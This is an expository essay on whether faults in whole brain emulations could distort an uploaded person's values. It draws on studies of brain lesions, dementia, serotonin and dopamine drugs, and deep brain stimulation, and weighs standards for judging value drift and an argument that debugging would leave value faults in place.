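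A bigger weakness is that the dilemmas were hypothetical. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts them with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. With real money at stake, patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently out of anger. The damage made them less emotional about harm to strangers in a story but more emotional about an insult to themselves, so it is too simple to say that it reduces emotion.

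Most evidence from ordinary life comes from individual cases. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985) described an accountant, known as EVR, who had a tumour removed from this region at 35. Afterwards he scored well above average on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about hypothetical social problems. But he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt in an unwise business partnership and divorced twice. A single case can't rule out other causes, though EVR had been a settled family man before his illness.

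People who suffer this damage as children usually do worse. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that lesions before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old and found that, unlike EVR, they reasoned poorly about moral questions even on paper. This suggests that emotion helps people learn moral rules, and that people who have learned the rules can keep them after losing the emotion. It supports the idea that an upload scanned in adulthood would start with most of the original's convictions, even if the circuits used to learn them were faulty. It is less certain whether she would act on those convictions.

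Damage to the hippocampus, a region better known for its role in memory, can also change moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. These patients approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and they showed stronger bodily signs of emotion. A fault in an upload's hippocampus could therefore affect her moral judgement as well as her memory.

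### Dementia, lesions and crime

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia destroys neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes, often in middle age. Its early signs include apathy, loss of sympathy for others and impulsive behaviour, while memory is usually less impaired than in Alzheimer's disease. In moral dilemmas, these patients tend to make the same choices as people with ventromedial damage, according to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*.

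Some of them also break the law. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for criminal behaviour that began during their illness. They found it in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioural variant (37%) and 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease (8%). Alzheimer's patients lose intellectual ability too, so that loss alone is not enough to produce the higher rate. But because frontotemporal patients also lose intellectual ability as the disease spreads, they are a less clear example of changed values in an intact mind than the people in Koenigs's experiment.

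Frontotemporal dementia can also alter deeper commitments. Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) studied 72 patients with the disease and found that seven had changed dramatically in their political or religious beliefs, style of dress or sense of self. In six of the seven, the disease mainly affected the right frontal lobe. Such changes seem much rarer than loss of restraint or sympathy.

Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, gathered 17 published cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. No single region was damaged in all of them. The team then used brain scans of healthy people to find which regions' activity normally rises and falls with that of each damaged spot. All 17 lesions were connected in this way to the same network, which includes areas involved in moral judgement and in assigning value to choices. The team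 found the same pattern in 23 more cases where the timing of the crime was less certain, and a different pattern for lesions that cause any of four other psychiatric or neurological problems.

A fault in an emulation could therefore affect moral behaviour even if it lay outside any "moral" region, because it could disturb the same network. But Darby's team started with people who had offended, and most people with brain lesions never commit a crime. We therefore can't tell from these cases how likely a given lesion, or a fault in an emulation, is to make someone a criminal.

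The change is sometimes reversible. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003) described a man who developed a sexual interest in children while a tumour was growing in his right frontal lobe. The interest disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour, returned when the tumour grew back, and disappeared again after a second operation. This sequence is better evidence that the tumour caused the interest than a single before-and-after comparison would be, though it concerns only one man.

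### Drugs that change the price of harm

Brain damage is a crude intervention, and doctors can't assign it at random. Drug experiments can compare similar healthy people, some of whom take a placebo. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. Compared with a placebo and a different drug, citalopram made them less willing to endorse personally harming someone in a dilemma, and less likely to punish unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The effects were stronger in people with more empathy. *Normal human variation*, an essay on human enhancement, warned against reading too much into answers about imaginary harm to innocent people.

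Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) partly met this objection in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* by using real electric shocks. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either citalopram or a placebo, and another 86 either levodopa or a placebo. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were for the volunteer in some trials and for an anonymous stranger in others. The experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end.

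Leaving out an adjustment for losses, the team's model of these choices is

value of accepting = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to pain. She is equally willing to accept or refuse shocks when each one earns her κ/(1 − κ) pounds.

| Who receives the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
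| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

For shocks to a stranger, the change from 44p to 73p corresponds to a rise in κ from about 0.31 to 0.42, so a moderate shift in one parameter can raise the price of hurting someone by two-thirds. Neither drug changed the volunteers' pain tolerance or had a clear effect on their mood, so they had few clues that their choices had changed.

Levodopa had a weaker effect. Volunteers on a placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Those on levodopa did not, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session. But Crockett and colleagues found no significant difference when they directly compared the two drugs on this measure, so this finding needs more support than the one for citalopram.

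It is also debatable whether citalopram made anyone more moral. It raised the price volunteers put on their own pain about as much as the price they put on a stranger's, which looks more like general caution. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a leading hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. An upload with too much serotonin signalling might seem kinder than the original but be less willing to take a risk for her children, and her family might welcome the kindness without noticing the caution.

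The same researcher led both experiments, and both used single doses. Weeks of treatment can have different effects. Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy volunteers either a placebo or escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, for at least three weeks. The drug made the volunteers' choices less sensitive to reward and punishment but had no clear effect on their attention or memory. In a survey of 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017) found that 46% reported some emotional blunting, although depression itself can cause this. Tens of millions of people take such drugs, and most remain recognisably themselves to their families. A long, moderate change in serotonin therefore seems usually to alter how strongly people feel and how cautious they are, while leaving their attachments and convictions largely unchanged.

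### How much damage a character survives

In Koenigs's experiment, the location of brain damage mattered more than whether a person had any. The 12 people in the brain-damaged comparison group had lesions outside the areas thought to be important for emotion, and their moral judgements were about the same as healthy people's, which is evidence that values can withstand some brain damage.

Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., lost much of the inner part of both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterward he could form almost no new lasting memories, but his IQ did not fall and he remained mild and polite. He had still changed in less visible ways. Nancy Hebben and colleagues (1985) found that he rated his hunger almost the same before and after a meal, and he once ate most of a second dinner soon after finishing the first.

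Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebral cortex to stop severe seizures. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) retested 53 such children an average of more than five years after surgery and found that IQ had changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had the operation in childhood and found that the remaining half contained the usual brain networks, with stronger connections between them than in other people. These results are often cited as proof that a mind can survive the loss of half its brain. They are weaker evidence that a person's values can survive it, because the children's characters were still forming and nobody knows what they would have become without the disease.

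Brain damage is easier to survive when it happens gradually. Lionel Feuillet and colleagues (2007) described a French civil servant whose skull was largely full of fluid. He had an IQ of 75, but he was married with two children and held a job. The fluid had built up over many years, which gave his brain time to adapt. In Parkinson's disease too, people typically lose more than half of the dopamine in the affected part of the striatum before anyone notices a problem with movement, partly because the remaining neurons release more.

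Some people change for the better after brain damage. Marcie King and colleagues (2020) asked relatives and friends to rate the personalities of 97 patients before and after a stroke, tumour operation or similar event. Some patients had improved in at least one respect, such as being less irritable, most often after damage near the front of the frontal lobes. Memories of what someone used to be like are unreliable, but the finding helps correct a literature that mostly describes people who got worse. An improvement would still be a value distortion if a fault in an emulation caused it.

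### From patients to uploads

The patients show that there are many states between an unchanged brain and a plainly broken one. EVR kept his intelligence for years while his life fell apart, and people on dopamine agonists can hold conversations and manage their affairs for a long time before anyone discovers the gambling. There is no obvious reason why an accurate enough model of a brain couldn't enter the same states, although some people expect the brain's internal feedback to either correct small errors completely or let them grow until the upload is plainly broken.

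Studies of patients are less helpful for estimating how likely such changes would be in an emulation. Doctors choose a dose of dopamine agonist strong enough to restore movement. A receptor density that is wrong by 5% might have a much smaller effect, and the clinical studies provide little evidence about doses that small. But an emulation could have many faults at once. In Weintraub's study, agonist users were about 10 percentage points more likely to have an impulse control disorder than other patients. If ten faults each independently gave an upload a 10% chance of a comparable change, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each fault carried a 2% chance, the total would be about 18%. Real faults would not be independent, and some might offset each other. Builders don't yet know how many faults there are or how strong each one is, and they would need to know both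 to estimate the risk.

An upload might also adapt less well than a patient. Living tissue can respond to a drug or lesion by changing its receptors, synapses and dopamine release. A model with frozen synapses can do little of this, and one with inaccurate rules for updating its synapses may adapt in the wrong way. An emulation's faults are also all present the first time it runs, like damage from a burst blood vessel, so it cannot adapt gradually as a brain can when fluid builds up over decades. If the update rules were good, however, the upload might still partly recover, as many stroke patients do.

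Parkinson's treatment suggests a mistake that builders could make. The disease usually spares the ventral striatum at first, while the dorsal (upper) part, which is more important for movement, loses much of its dopamine. One explanation for the compulsions is that a dose large enough for the dorsal part overloads the ventral part. Suppose the dorsal part has 30% of its normal dopamine signalling and the ventral part has 80%. A drug that adds 60 points to both brings the dorsal part to 90% and the ventral part to 140%. Builders who found an upload moving too slowly might turn up dopamine throughout the model until she walked normally, and so create a less visible fault in her motives.

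The patients are a better guide to what kind of change to look for. Weaker restraint, blunted sympathy, apathy and altered caution recur across different drugs, injuries and diseases, while a sudden new ideology is rare. Tests of an upload could reasonably start with the common changes. But no drug or lesion is much like a wrong equation running in every simulated cell, so if patients don't show a certain kind of distortion, that is only weak evidence that uploads won't show it either.

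Faults in software should be easier to undo than lesions. Once builders knew which receptor value was wrong, they could correct it in every cell at once, without the withdrawal symptoms that make it hard for some patients to taper off agonists. The recovery of Corvol's patients suggests that compulsive habits learned over months or years can fade once their cause is gone. But doctors knew which drug to stop. With an upload, someone would first have to notice that the upload's wishes had changed, and then find the cause among a very large number of parameters.

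## When is a changed value an error, and how much change is too much?

People also change without being copied, so an upload who wants different things from the original is not necessarily faulty. Whether a change is an error depends on its cause, while how much is too much depends on what has changed and how far. For example, if a wrong receptor value made an upload slightly fonder of jazz, that would be an error, but it would hardly matter.

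### Three causes of change

A woman's values might change after she is uploaded because the emulation has a fault, because she is reacting to being uploaded, or because she is growing as anyone does. We can separate these causes by comparing four versions of her. The scores below are invented, and rate each version out of 10 two years after the scan.

| | Interest in food | Affection for her daughter |
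|---|---|---|
| O: the original on the day of the scan | 8 | 9 |
| L: the original, if she had lived on | 7 | 9 |
| P: a flawless upload with the same experiences | 4 | 9 |
| U: the actual upload | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary growth (L − O) | −1 | 0 |
| Response to being uploaded (P − L) | −3 | 0 |
| Value distortion (U − P) | −1 | −4 |

The last three rows add up to the whole change, U − O. If a fault alters how she reacts to being uploaded, the altered reaction counts as distortion, because a flawless upload would have reacted differently.

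For an emulated woman, losing interest in food is a sensible response to having a body that never needs any. But if the builders meant her to have a normal appetite and left out the hormone that signals hunger, the loss is an error in the emulation's inputs. They could check by adding the hormone and seeing whether she looks forward to meals again. Loving her daughter doesn't depend on having a stomach, so a fault is a likelier explanation if she stops loving her. But the daughter might also refuse to accept a computer program as her mother, and after a year of rejection even a flawless emulation might love her less.

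Nobody can observe the flawless upload, and if the scan destroys the brain, nobody can observe how the original would have lived on either. Builders would have to rely on clues such as timing to tell errors from ordinary reactions. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, and suggest testing the upload immediately, before she has had much time to react. That would help detect a wrong receptor value but not wrong update rules, whose effects would appear only after she had begun reacting to her new life. Another clue is how widely she has changed. A mother hurt by her daughter's rejection should still love her son, whereas a fault in her opioid system would probably affect both attachments.

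The causes of a personality change are already hard to separate in patients who have deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a chosen part of the brain. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* compared 17 people with Parkinson's disease who had stimulators with 15 who had a pump that delivers levodopa into the gut. Looking back, 11 of the 17 with stimulators and 10 of the 15 with pumps said they had become less conscientious. The similarity suggests that the electrodes may not be the cause, though both treatments could have caused the change in different ways. In an Australian study described in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, personality changes after surgery were most pronounced when the disease was getting worse.

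### How much people change anyway

Psychologists usually measure stability by testing the same people twice, years apart, and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means the old scores don't help predict the new ones. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) pooled 152 long-term studies of personality and adjusted the results to a gap of about seven years. The correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at about 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70.

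Part of this movement is noise in the questionnaires. If r is the correlation after several years and q is the correlation when people repeat the test within a few weeks, the typical size of the real change, in standard deviations, is roughly

typical change = √(2(q − r))

If q is 0.85, a plausible value for a good questionnaire, the typical change over seven years is about 0.65 standard deviations for a 30-year-old and 0.47 for a 60-year-old. A rise of 0.47 would make someone of average warmth warmer than about 68% of people.

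Changes can be much larger over a lifetime. Rodica Damian and colleagues (2019) retested 1,795 Americans 50 years after they had answered a personality questionnaire in high school. Even after a correction for measurement error, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.31. Depending on the trait, 20 to 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

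Broad values also last fairly well. In the 1950s Lowell Kelly retested couples who were first tested nearly 20 years earlier, when they were engaged. The correlations between the two tests were about 0.5 for values such as the importance of religion or money, but only about 0.1 for attitudes to particular things such as housekeeping. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events, and being uploaded would surely be such an event.

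A change in an upload can be explained as growth only by time the upload has experienced. Builders might take ten years to turn a scan into a running model, but the upload would experience none of those years. A 60-year-old who woke up as an upload 0.47 standard deviations less warm than the original would have changed as much as people typically do in seven years, without experiencing any time in between.

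### Four possible standards

Builders could hold an upload to any of four standards, which give different verdicts on the two losses.

| Standard | She loses interest in food | She loses affection for her daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Her values match the original's on the day of the scan | Fails | Fails |
| She has changed no more than she would have anyway | Fails at first, might pass after many years | Fails at first, might pass later |
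| The original would have endorsed the change | Probably passes | Almost certainly fails |
| The upload endorses the change | Passes if she doesn't miss eating | Passes if she no longer minds |

Matching the original's values is a sensible standard for the first day, when the upload has had no time to grow. After that, all growth would count as failure, and an upload with frozen synapses, who could never learn anything, might pass forever. The standard also relies heavily on the original's values on the day she was scanned, probably near the end of her life. If she was depressed that day, or gambling compulsively because of a Parkinson's drug, a perfect match would include the depression or the gambling.

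A limit based on ordinary change allows for growth, but builders would have to set it using averages across people. In a large American survey, Rin Reczek and colleagues (2023) found that about 6% of adult children had been estranged from their mothers at some point. Estrangement doesn't always mean that a mother has stopped loving her child, but losing that love is within the range of human experience, even if it might have been very unlikely for a particular mother. Separate limits on each trait can also miss a pattern across traits. If ten unrelated traits were each as likely to improve as to worsen, all ten would worsen in only one case in 1,024. A systematic error could easily worsen all ten while keeping each within its limit.

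Asking whether the original person would endorse a change handles harmless changes better. She might have been willing to give up an interest in food, and she could leave a list of changes she would accept. But people are poor judges of how they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people and found that, at every age, they reported having changed considerably in the past decade but expected to change little in the next. Her list would therefore probably be too short. She might also choose to keep a prejudice that she would later have been glad to lose.

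Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in dementia. Ronald Dworkin (1993) held that doctors should follow the wishes a patient recorded while she was competent, even if she now seems content and would want something else. Rebecca Dresser (1995) replied that doctors owe more to the patient in front of them than to the person she used to be. An upload would have a stronger case than Dworkin's patient for having her current wishes followed. Dworkin gives priority to the earlier wishes partly because the patient can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, but an upload might do this very well. Whether the original's wishes should override the upload's depends on whether a fault has damaged the upload's judgement.

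### Can an upload judge her own values?

Adults normally decide for themselves what to care about, which seems a reason to respect an upload's approval of her new values. But she would form that approval with the emotions and judgement that the fault may have altered. For example, a mother who no longer feels affection for her daughter may also have lost whatever would have made this horrify her.

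She might even give convincing reasons for a change that did not come from reasoning. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements on moral issues. The researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked the participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

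An upload's approval is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose builders see a change in her values and think there is a 50% chance that a fault caused it, and that she would approve of the change 80% of the time if a fault caused it and 95% of the time if not. Her approval lowers the chance of a fault only to about 46%, but her disapproval raises it to 80%. These numbers are invented, but as long as most people approve of themselves either way, builders learn more from a complaint that she doesn't feel like herself than from an assurance that she is fine.

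Deep brain stimulation is the closest real parallel to an emulation error that changes values, because doctors can switch off the stimulation that may have changed a patient's values and ask the patient again. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical woman with anorexia who welcomes her new desires while the stimulation is on and is horrified by them once it is off. Her judgment depends on whether the stimulation is on when she is asked, so a single answer can't show which desires are really hers.

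Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think that someone's true self depends on what she is like now, regardless of her history. A woman with long-standing obsessive-compulsive disorder might be more herself without her obsessions, even if they have dominated her life. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, object that on this view her present values could be judged only by those same values, which are the ones in doubt. They would look for values that fit together, agree with her rational beliefs and tend to last. In practice, they would ask a patient to reflect over time, with her brain stimulator on and with it off. The woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder could still reject her obsessions if they conflicted with what she valued.

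This approach should expose a brief or isolated desire, but it is less reliable for an upload, because a fault in her software would never go away on its own. After a year her distorted values would have lasted, and they might fit together well because she had arranged her life around them. Builders should therefore also compare her values with those the original held for decades. If they suspected a particular fault, they could also correct it temporarily and ask her about the change with and without the correction. If she wanted the same thing both times, they could respect her wish. If she preferred whichever state she was in, they would need some other reason to choose.

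Patients disagree about what deep brain stimulation does to them. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* describes interviews with people who received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt they had become more themselves, while others experienced particular changes in their behaviour as alien. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) treated a man who became devoted to Johnny Cash's music while his stimulator was working. When its battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Stimulation apparently caused the new taste, but he enjoyed it and it did no harm, so there was little reason to correct it.

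Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) describe the hardest case, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation let him move but made him manic, and his doctors judged him unable to make decisions while it was on. With it off, he could think clearly but was severely disabled, and in that state he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer interprets his choice as mainly about authenticity, or being himself. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls such interpretations somewhat speculative, since Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony.

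Whatever his reasons, he accepted the mania as a condition of being able to move, which is different from thinking that his manic desires were good. A dying person might similarly agree to an upload she expects to be distorted, because the alternative is death. Her consent could justify running the upload, but it wouldn't make the distorted values hers.

Patients and their families sometimes disagree about whether the patient has changed after deep brain stimulation. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings of the patients' personality and speech before surgery. Afterwards, caregivers and clinicians rated them as significantly worse, while the patients' own ratings hardly changed. The families may have seen apathy and loss of restraint that the patients couldn't, although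 exhausted caregivers can also judge harshly. The results in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* are more reassuring. In that study, 49 patients named the characteristics they most feared losing, and after treatment both they and their care partners rated those characteristics as stronger than before.

*Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 publications from this debate. Of these, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies, and only two reported original quantitative data. Builders of emulations therefore can't yet use deep brain stimulation patients to estimate how often an upload would misjudge a change in herself.

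### Which changes count most

Most people would care more about a mother's lost affection than her lost appetite. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) measured this kind of difference in five studies of imaginary cases. In one, 148 Americans read about a man, Jim, who has part of his brain replaced, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when the operation left his mind unchanged, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

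In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated from 0 to 100% how much each pill would change the person taking it.

| What the pill removes | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ability to recognise celebrities | 18.9% |
| Enjoyment of a favourite food | 28.4% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |

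None of these is quite the same as ceasing to love a daughter, but the ratings suggest that people would consider that far more serious than losing interest in food. Builders could use such judgements to set stricter limits on changes in honesty and affection than on changes in taste.

The pattern also appears in people who have watched a real mind change. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. They asked, for example, whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed and those with ALS the least, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. With other symptoms held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in moral change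 went with a 0.73 rise in how changed the patient seemed. Memory loss had no measurable effect across the whole group.

That result doesn't prove that memory is unimportant. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, though it could have been due to chance. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and whether the patient seemed like a stranger, so the relative's general bitterness could have raised both scores.

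*One—But Not the Same* summarises critics' objection that such studies confuse being the same individual with being similar. The objection matters for deciding whether an upload is literally the original, but it matters less for deciding how much the person has changed, because fidelity is a matter of similarity.

In practice, people's judgements of sameness depend on whether they like the change. *One—But Not the Same* cites an experiment by Kevin Tobia (2015) in which people were more likely to say that someone was still the same person if he had become morally better than if he had become morally worse. A family might therefore insist that an upload was still their mother because a fault had made her more patient and generous.

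## Why might faults in values survive when faults in ability are fixed?

The first version of a human emulation would probably not work, and its builders might spend years finding and correcting faults. They could correct only the faults they noticed. If faults in speech, memory and reasoning are easier to notice than faults in affection or anger, an emulation that finally worked could still have many faults in its values.

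### The debugging argument

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) compares ways of making people much more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation is much more likely than the alternatives, such as gene editing, to produce a mind with distorted or alien values, and that the way builders work might even select for such values. A comment under another LessWrong post, *Straightforward Steps to Marginally Improve Odds of Whole Brain Emulation*, gives part of the reasoning. The comment links to the overview and is probably also by Benson-Tilsen.

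Nobody understands the brain well enough to model all of it from first principles, so the builders of an emulation would copy what they could and settle the remaining details by seeing what works.

The next premise is that faults in ability are easier to see than faults in values. Anyone can check whether an upload solves a problem, but it is harder to tell "whether you're feeling angry at the right times", as the comment puts it. The right amount of anger at a brother's joke depends on the joke, the brother and the person, whereas a wrong answer in arithmetic is wrong whoever gives it. Benson-Tilsen makes the related point that builders testing parts of an emulation separately would not know what to compare each part with.

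The last premise is that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is easier to model than the structures beneath it. The cortex is fairly uniform, so a good model of one patch should help with the rest. The structures beneath it include the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply many innate drives. They are more varied and would need more scientific work to model. If the premise is right, builders could have a working cortex long before they had an accurate hypothalamus. According to the comment, this would undermine a main reason for trusting uploads, which is that they have whatever makes people capable of love, care and wisdom.

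As an invented example, suppose an emulation starts with 100 faults that affect ability and 100 that affect values. Each round of testing finds and fixes 30% of the remaining ability faults but only 5% of the remaining value faults.

| Rounds of testing | Ability faults left | Value faults left | Share of remaining faults that affect values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 34 | 86 | 71% |
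| 6 | 12 | 74 | 86% |
| 9 | 4 | 63 | 94% |

The testing has not damaged her values, and she has fewer value faults after nine rounds than she had at the start. The danger is that the builders will stop here because the upload now works. At the same rate, they would need about 59 rounds to reduce the value faults to five.

### Are the deeper structures harder to model?

Surveys of gene activity support the claim that neurons are more varied in the lower parts of the brain than in the upper parts, which include the cortex. Zizhen Yao and colleagues (2023) sorted the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 clusters and found more types of neuron in the lower parts. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) found high diversity in the human midbrain and hindbrain. But Yao's team also found that the many types in the lower brain resemble one another more closely. Builders might therefore need only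 a smaller set of basic models, each adjusted slightly to fit similar types, though similar cells are also easier to confuse.

Another commenter in the *Straightforward Steps* discussion suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evolution tends to add features to the brain through special kinds of neuron, synapse or receptor, while learning mostly changes the strength of existing synapses. If so, a scan that captured synapses well but receptors poorly would preserve much of what a person had learned but lose some of her evolved drives.

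*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes how long it took to model one small circuit in the hypothalamus. When a baby suckles, its mother's oxytocin neurons fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone that makes her milk flow. Gareth Leng and other researchers spent decades working out how the cells do this. In their successful 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, which in the textbook account only receive signals.

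Leng's group worked with cells that are unusually easy to study and whose function everyone knew. Builders working upward from single cells would often not know what a circuit was supposed to do. If a circuit that helps a person forgive her friends never produced its normal activity, they might not know that anything was missing.

Current research also leans towards the cortex. According to Asimov Press, existing mouse models cover only single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. *Straightforward Steps* found only 107 individual neurons that researchers had matched with a full electrical model, and these came from a study of cortical cells.

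But the cortex also contributes to values. It includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where damage altered moral judgement in Koenigs's patients, and the insula, which helps people avoid food that once made them sick. In one study that Byrnes cites, a new taste set off two chemical changes in the insula's neurons. Both began within half an hour, and one lasted about three hours and the other about eight. These changes could link a meal to nausea much later in the day. A modeller who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would miss this. Few people would mind if an upload merely failed to learn which foods to avoid, but Byrnes suspects that other kinds of learning and thinking also depend on such slow processes.

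Some deep structures may also be easier to check than the argument implies. The hypothalamus controls hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release, all of which researchers can measure. It is small, and its basic functions are similar across mammals, so builders could practise on mice. They could therefore get the deeper structures right before turning to the cortex. The obstacle would be money, because a company could sell the work of an emulated cortex that solved problems, while few customers would pay for an accurate hypothalamus.

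### Would ability and values fail together?

If faults in values usually damaged reasoning too, builders would find many of them while fixing the reasoning. Thomas Brozoski and colleagues (1979) removed most of the dopamine from part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys became almost as bad at a test of working memory as monkeys that had lost that part of the cortex, and drugs that restored dopamine signalling improved their performance. So builders could not produce a competent upload while ignoring dopamine.

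Suppose 40 of the 100 value faults in the invented example also impair reasoning, so builders fix them as quickly as they fix ability faults. After nine rounds, about two of those 40 remain, along with 38 of the other 60. The overlap reduces the number of surviving value faults by just over a third, from 63 to about 40.

Fixing faults in ability would also fix more faults in values if builders demanded more than success on short tests. Antonio Damasio argues that people need emotion to make sensible decisions in their own lives. His evidence includes patients such as EVR, an accountant who lost his jobs and savings after brain surgery. An upload with a similar fault would pass an examination but might fail at running a household for a year. A builder who wanted only a good programmer might never test the upload on a task like that.

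Relatives are better placed than builders to notice a change in character, but they may not recognise its cause. Josh Woolley and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 252 patients with degenerative brain diseases. About half of those with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia had first received a psychiatric diagnosis, most often depression, compared with 23% of those with Alzheimer's disease. People had noticed that something was wrong but attributed it to a more familiar illness. Relatives of an upload would have an even easier explanation, since anyone might be withdrawn or irritable after learning that she had become software. They also could not judge her character until she could hold a conversation, and by then the builders might have settled most of the design.

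Neurons also regulate themselves, which could remove some faults without anyone noticing them. Timothy O'Leary and colleagues (2014) built model neurons that adjust their own ion channels to keep their activity near a target. When they deleted one type of channel, some neurons compensated completely, but in others the adjustment itself made the cell malfunction. Even a neuron that compensates completely, returning to a normal level of activity, may still respond differently from the original.

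The argument at least partly survives these objections, but they make it depend on what builders choose to count as working. The case that value faults would make up a larger share of the faults at the end than at the start is fairly strong. It is weaker for the claim that enough would remain to change what a person cares about, because nobody knows how many there would be to begin with.

### From silence to a slight change in trust

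The failures of a faulty emulation could range from obvious to almost invisible. Human parallels suggest roughly this order, though a single fault could produce several of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Possible cause | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent activity | Too little excitation | The builders, within seconds |
| Seizure-like activity | Too little inhibition | The builders, within seconds |
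| Psychosis or mania | Wrong receptor or hormone levels | Anyone who spoke to her for a few days |
| Flattened motivation | A fault in the circuits that start actions | Someone who left her alone for a day |
| Slightly altered trust, empathy or patience | A small fault in receptors or learning | Someone who had known the original for years |

The first two outcomes follow from how activity spreads. Let m be the average number of further spikes that each spike leads to a few milliseconds later, after subtracting the spikes that inhibition prevents. Without new input, 1,000 spikes become

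1,000 × m^k

after k steps. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann (2018) estimated from recordings in rats, cats and monkeys that m is typically about 0.98. After 100 steps, 1,000 spikes would then have dwindled to about 133. If a mistake lowered m by 5%, fewer than one would remain. If it raised m by 5%, there would be about 17,400, and the activity would keep growing until something stopped it.

Henry Markram and colleagues (2015) found similar sensitivity in a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, which switched abruptly between irregular activity and synchronised bursts as they changed the simulated calcium level. Systematic errors are therefore not always the hardest to catch. One that upset the overall balance of excitation and inhibition would show on the first run, and builders would have to fix it before doing anything else. The systematic errors likely to survive are those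 that leave total activity about right.

A fault in one type of receptor can cause psychosis. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the immune system attacks NMDA receptors. Josep Dalmau and colleagues (2008) described 100 patients, all of whom first had psychiatric symptoms or memory problems. Of these patients, 76 had seizures and 88 became unresponsive at some stage. One kind of fault can produce several of the outcomes in the table as it worsens. Most of the patients recovered well, so the attack had not destroyed the basis of their characters.

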